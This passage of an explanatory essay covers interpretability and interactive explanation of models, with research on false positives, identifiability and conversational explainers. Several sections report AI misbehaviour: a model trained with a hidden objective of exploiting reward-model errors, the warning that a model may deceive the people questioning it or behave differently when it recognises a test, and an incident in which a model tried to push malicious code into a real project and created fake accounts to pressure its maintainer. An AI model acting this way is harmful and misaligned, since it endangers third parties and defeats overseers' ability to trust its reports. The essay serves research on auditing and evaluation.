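- **Place coordinates.** Probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, tried to predict the latitude and longitude of named places. Here the randomised networks kept the trained embeddings, the numbers that stand for each token at the input. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the final layers the difference was far too large to be chance.

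A probe can succeed on a random network because the input already contains useful information, some of which survives the random layers. Comparing a probe's results with guessing therefore doesn't separate what the model computed from what was already in the words. Even if a probe does better on the trained model than on every randomised network, this shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

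The experiment did not measure how large a difference had to be for the test to detect it, so the sentiment result does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Jill had the same problem when her average missed the cutoff.

### When several explanations fit equally well

A method can have a low error rate and still fail to single out one explanation. *Dead Salmons* proves this with a tiny network whose input *X* is 0 or 1. Two components, *A* and *B*, each copy *X*, and the output is 1 if either component is 1, so the output always equals *X*.

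A researcher looking for the circuit might switch off *B* by setting it to 0. The output still equals *X*, so *A* alone seems to be the circuit. Switching off *A* instead makes *B* alone seem to be the circuit. The explanations "*A*", "*B*" and "both" all predict the output perfectly, and more data cannot distinguish them. Preferring the simplest explanation rules out "both" but gives no reason to choose *A* over *B*, since exchanging them leaves the network unchanged. In the paper's terms, the explanation is not identifiable.

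A different intervention solves the problem. If the researcher sets *A* to 1, the output is 1 whatever the input. Someone who believed that *B* was the whole circuit would wrongly predict an output of 0 when *X* is 0. Setting *B* to 1 refutes the claim that *A* is the whole circuit in the same way, which leaves the explanation that both are part of it. But this works because the researcher knows where the two pathways are. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the rival explanations, and until someone finds them, a researcher can honestly report only that several explanations fit.

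*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with a neuron that makes a translation model choose the masculine form in Spanish. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to the person's sex or, if it is biased, to the profession. More sentences of the same kind can't show which, so the researcher needs sentences about women doctors or men in other jobs.

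### Planted traits and misses

Researchers use randomised networks to measure how often a method finds something that is not there. To measure how often it misses something that is present, they need models with known traits, so they plant a trait on purpose.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed these programs would score highly. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective using behavioural tests, searches of the training data and an interpretability tool that splits activations into simpler components. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read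 its replies, and did not find the objective.

The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but it does not provide a miss rate. All four teams examined the same model, and only one worked without the weights and data. A planted objective may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident, because its training data contain documents about it. Developers face this uncertainty when they argue that their own models are safe. In its *Risk Report* (2026), the AI company Anthropic concedes that some kinds of misalignment that appear only in certain situations may be harder to find than it expects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, assesses the company's argument but relies only on the internal version of the report.

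### Whether exploratory work needs tests

One objection is that these demands would stifle early research, when people are looking for ideas. *Dead Salmons* partly accepts this and exempts hypothesis-generating work from its framework. For example, a researcher browsing a network's components for interesting patterns does not need a p-value for each.

The exemption ends when someone relies on one of those patterns, for example to argue that a model is safe. The search then becomes a source of error. Someone who screens 10,000 irrelevant components at a false positive rate of 5% will find about 500 that look important, some of them very convincing. Testing the 500 again on the same prompts would prove little, because the researcher chose them for how they behaved on those prompts. On fresh prompts, about 25 would still pass by chance, so the second test also needs a stricter cutoff. The same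 problem arises when someone asks a model many questions in turn.

Testing an explanation against randomised networks takes less computation than it may seem. Twenty randomised networks are enough to get a p-value below 0.05, provided that none of them matches the real one. They don't need training, and for some comparisons a researcher can scramble the activations of a single layer instead of running a new network.

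## Letting the person who asks put further questions

Even a well-tested explanation of the right thing can be useless to the person who asked for it. Watson observes that most methods treat an explanation as a product, computed once and given to everyone in the same form. He sees explanation as a process in which at least two agents exchange questions and answers about causes.

### Explanations as answers

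Many twentieth-century philosophers treated an explanation as an argument or model with certain features. Carl Hempel, for example, thought an explanation should derive the event from general laws. Watson sides with Bas van Fraassen, who objected in 1980 that this leaves out the context. On van Fraassen's view, an explanation answers a question, and the same question can need different answers in different situations. "Why did Jack get this diagnosis?" might mean why Jack and not his brother, or why this disease and not flu.

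Watson infers that if van Fraassen is right, no list of conditions is both necessary and sufficient for a successful explanation. This seems to conflict with Watson's use of Woodward's three conditions, which he presents as such a list. The two views are compatible if the three conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so that an explanation that meets them may still not help Jack.

Jack and Jill show why one explanation can't serve everybody. Jill wants to recognise the disease earlier in future patients, so an account of gene activity and cells would satisfy her. Jack wants to treat his own condition, preferably by changing his habits, so he needs an account in terms of familiar bodily functions. A report containing both accounts would not solve the problem, because each answer may confuse them or raise a question nobody foresaw.

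Both of them are now asking about the disease, although Jack began by asking about *f*, and this shift is easy to miss in conversation. Jack might hear that *f* would have cleared him if his heart rate had been lower, and then ask how to slow his heart. His question assumes that the answer was about his body, when it was about the program. Whoever answers him has to work out at every turn whether he is asking about *f* or the disease.

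Watson's model for such exchanges comes from the philosopher Douglas Walton, who describes explanation as a dialogue in which one party passes understanding to another. Walton concentrated on how the parties can tell that they have finished. Watson is more interested in the middle, when they explore a system's behaviour together, and he takes over a distinction between three kinds of explanation:

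- A **trace explanation** lists the steps a system took, for instance that it checked heart rate, then temperature, then returned the disease.
- A **strategic explanation** describes its general approach, perhaps that it looks for combinations of readings that are rare in healthy people.
- A **deep explanation** fills gaps in what the parties know. Jack might mention that he ran up the stairs before the nurse took his pulse, and Jill could then enter his resting pulse to see whether the diagnosis changes.

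Watson says that current methods offer trace or strategic explanations at best. But LIME and SHAP don't offer even these, because they use only a model's inputs and outputs and so cannot list its steps.

### Early interactive methods

Watson claims that interactive explanations have two advantages. They fit the user because they respond to her questions. They also promote trust because she can clear up whatever puzzles her one step at a time, until she either is satisfied that the model is working properly or finds the error.

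Watson found few methods that let users ask follow-up questions. MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations) lets users choose the features they care about, then describes the model in a short set of rules using those features. LIMEtree, by Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach, lets people question a model interactively and guarantees a degree of local accuracy, but its code was not public when Watson wrote. He admits that none of these methods had become popular and adds that none was yet two years old. The claim about their age was out of date by the time the paper appeared in 2022, since MUSE dates from 2019.

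Interactive explanations have since become common in research. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of 85 articles, counted 44 that used interfaces where people could adjust or query an explanation. Most of the systems it describes are prototypes, so the count doesn't show that hospitals or banks use them. *ReasonX* (2026) presents a tool that lets users add or withdraw constraints, such as keeping fixed a feature they cannot change, and reuse part of one answer in the next query. The paper cites interviews in which practitioners preferred interactive explanations to static ones, but people can prefer an explanation without learning more from it.

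### Understanding, trust and over-reliance

Trusting a model helps people only when the model is right. A conversation that made Jack trust *f* just as much when it was wrong would harm him. To test Watson's claim, researchers therefore have to measure both what people understand and what they do when the model makes a mistake.

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tried to measure both. Their 306 participants each judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with a prediction from a model that was right 70% of the time. A control group saw only the prediction. The other groups could also consult five kinds of explanation, through a dashboard, one of two scripted conversations with buttons, or an open-ended conversation with an assistant built on the language model GPT-4.

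The abstract reports that conversation improved understanding and trust compared with the dashboard, but the study's tests found no significant improvement in either. The effect on reliance was much clearer. When participants had first decided correctly and the model was wrong, the control group kept their answer 57% of the time, compared with 29% for the dashboard group, 23% and 26% for the scripted conversation groups, and 11% for the GPT-4 group. Only the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the dashboard group. The researchers ran the GPT-4 group as a follow-up outside their registered plan, so the result needs repeating.

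The GPT-4 group also did significantly worse than the dashboard and scripted groups on the objective measure of understanding, but this measure is doubtful. It compared the inputs that participants said had mattered most to their own decisions with the SHAP ranking for the model, so someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would have scored badly.

A smaller experiment found no benefit from conversation. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) asked 42 people to predict bicycle rentals with the help of a flawed model and plots of how it used each input. Some could question a language-model assistant, and the others had a fixed page of questions and answers. Later, without this help, those who had used the assistant answered 50% of the questions about the model correctly, and the others 47%. The two groups identified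 34% and 31% of the model's weak spots respectively, and neither difference was significant.

Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a larger sample would change this, but their study could easily have missed a real effect. With about 21 people in each group, a standard test would detect a difference of half a standard deviation only about a third of the time. Participants also made little use of the help available.

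The most encouraging result comes from a tool that corrects misreadings. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol (co-designer of LIMEtree) and Hettiachchi (2026) first interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit decision. The participants read the explanations fairly well, but when one didn't contain what they wanted, they usually didn't notice and made up an answer. When they saw curves of how the prediction would change with each input, all nine took some feature of a curve, such as its steepness, as a sign of how important that input had been. When an ordinary chatbot replied with a more suitable explanation, people often kept their mistaken reading because the chatbot never told them why it was wrong.

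Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that tells people when an explanation cannot answer their question, and tested it on 316 people. One group saw only the explanation and a brief note on what it conveyed. A second group could also put questions to the chatbot. For a third group, the chatbot also supplied an explanation that could answer the question. Everyone then took a ten-question test without the chatbot. For six of the questions, the correct response was that the explanation did not contain the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

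| Group | Attribution scores, answerable questions | Attribution scores, unanswerable questions | Curves, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 68 | 29 | 16 |
| Chatbot that states the limits | 79 | 50 | 34 |
| Chatbot that also supplies another explanation | 80 | 66 | 61 |

The participants also improved on the questions that had an answer, so they hadn't just learned to answer "cannot tell". Their ratings of how easy the explanation was to understand did not change significantly, so asking people whether they understood would have missed most of the gain. But the chatbot groups spent about 50% longer on the study, and no group received the same corrections as fixed text, so the improvement may come from the warnings rather than the dialogue. Xuan and colleagues did not measure reliance.

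The evidence is limited. It comes mostly from lay people working online with small models of loans and bicycles, and none of the studies tested doctors like Jill. It gives some support to the claim that a well-designed dialogue can improve understanding, but none to the claim that dialogue produces the right kind of trust. The GPT-4 result suggests that a fluent explainer may produce the wrong kind.

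### Asking a language model about itself

People can talk to a language model, whereas Jack cannot talk to *f*. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose using this ability to help people understand the model itself. They define agentic interpretability by three components: the model assists proactively, for example by offering a clarification that nobody requested; the exchange runs over many turns; and each side builds a mental model of the other. The language model keeps track of what the person knows and misunderstands, and the person learns to predict the language model.

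This comes close to Walton's deep explanation, but it has a weakness that Watson's examples lack, because the system has to explain itself. In the tool Xuan and colleagues built, a language model interprets the question and words the reply, but ordinary programs compute the explanation from a separate credit model. Kim and colleagues admit that language models have little insight into why they behave as they do, and compare them to native speakers who talk fluently but cannot state the rules of their grammar. They hope a person and a model can work out the reasons for the model's behavior together by going through hypothetical cases.

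A model might also mislead people on purpose. Kim and colleagues warn that their approach depends on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour in a deceptive one. For high-stakes safety work they recommend what they call inspective methods, such as mechanistic interpretability, which examine the model's internals. They also suggest combining the two approaches by questioning a model while switching off some of its connections or amplifying some of its activations, much as surgeons talk to a patient during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers could see inside it. The idea is attractive, but they offer it as a hypothetical example and report no experiment. Models with planted traits would be good ones to try it on.

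Another objection is that a conversation leaves nothing for other people to examine, whereas a list of SHAP scores looks the same to everyone. Kim and colleagues reply that the model can finish by writing a summary, like the minutes of a meeting, for people to check and correct. But a model that left something out of the conversation could leave it out of the summary too, so other people would need the full transcript and a way to test what it contains.

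A shared record also doesn't make the result repeatable. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) object that the user's questions become part of the method, so the interpretation depends on the conversation's path. Even with only five possible questions at each of six turns, a conversation could take 15,625 paths. This makes it hard to repeat a result, compare two methods fairly or isolate what caused a difference. Kim and colleagues had acknowledged the same difficulty and suggested using language models to play the part of the user, which would make trials cheaper but wouldn't show that people learn anything.

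A recent incident shows why researchers can't rely only on what a model says about how it will behave. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project by submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

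Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the test in simulation. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. The model's answer about harm may well have been correct, but it was not a reliable sign that the model would hold back.

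During the simulated tests, Mythos 5 also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. This reasoning conflicts with the model's answers when questioned, although it seems to explain the attacks. Asking again would only produce another statement, so to find out what causes the attacks, researchers have to change the situation or the model's internals and see whether the attacks become less frequent.

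### Many questions, many chances of error

Free questioning also conflicts with Watson's demand for error rates. Suppose Jill asks about 20 of *f*'s inputs in turn and runs a separate test on each, with a false positive rate of 5%. If none of the inputs matters and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. In a real conversation the tests would rarely be independent, since one answer prompts the next question, but the danger is the same. If she then tells Jack only about the one striking result, he can't know that she tested 19 other inputs.

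She could use a stricter cutoff by dividing the 5% by 20, which gives each test a false positive rate of 0.25% and keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. But this makes real effects easier to miss. In the earlier example with 25 patients, her power to detect an average fall of 0.5 in the risk score would drop from 80% to 38%, and she would need 54 patients to bring it back to 80%. She would also have to decide beforehand how many questions to ask, which defeats the purpose of an open conversation.

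Watson concedes that his demands "may occasionally be incompatible" but does not discuss this case. One remedy is to test on fresh data, as it is for a researcher who screens a network's components. Jill can query *f* as many times as she likes. When an answer seems worth relying on, she writes it down as a precise claim, together with the result that would refute it, and tests it once on patients whose data she did not use in her earlier queries. Her false positive rate for that claim is then 5%, however many queries led to it.

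The same procedure works for a language model. Suppose a model tells an engineer that it refuses questions about drug doses unless the user claims to be a nurse. She can ask a colleague to write new pairs of prompts that differ only in that claim, and count the refusals. Kim and colleagues propose a similar test of human understanding, in which a person predicts how a model will treat new examples. The engineer's test also partly answers Zhu and colleagues, because another engineer can repeat it without repeating the conversation. It doesn't depend on the model describing itself honestly, although a model that recognises a test may still behave differently in use.

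If the claim fails, the engineer can go back to the conversation and look for a better one, but she will need another set of prompts to test it.
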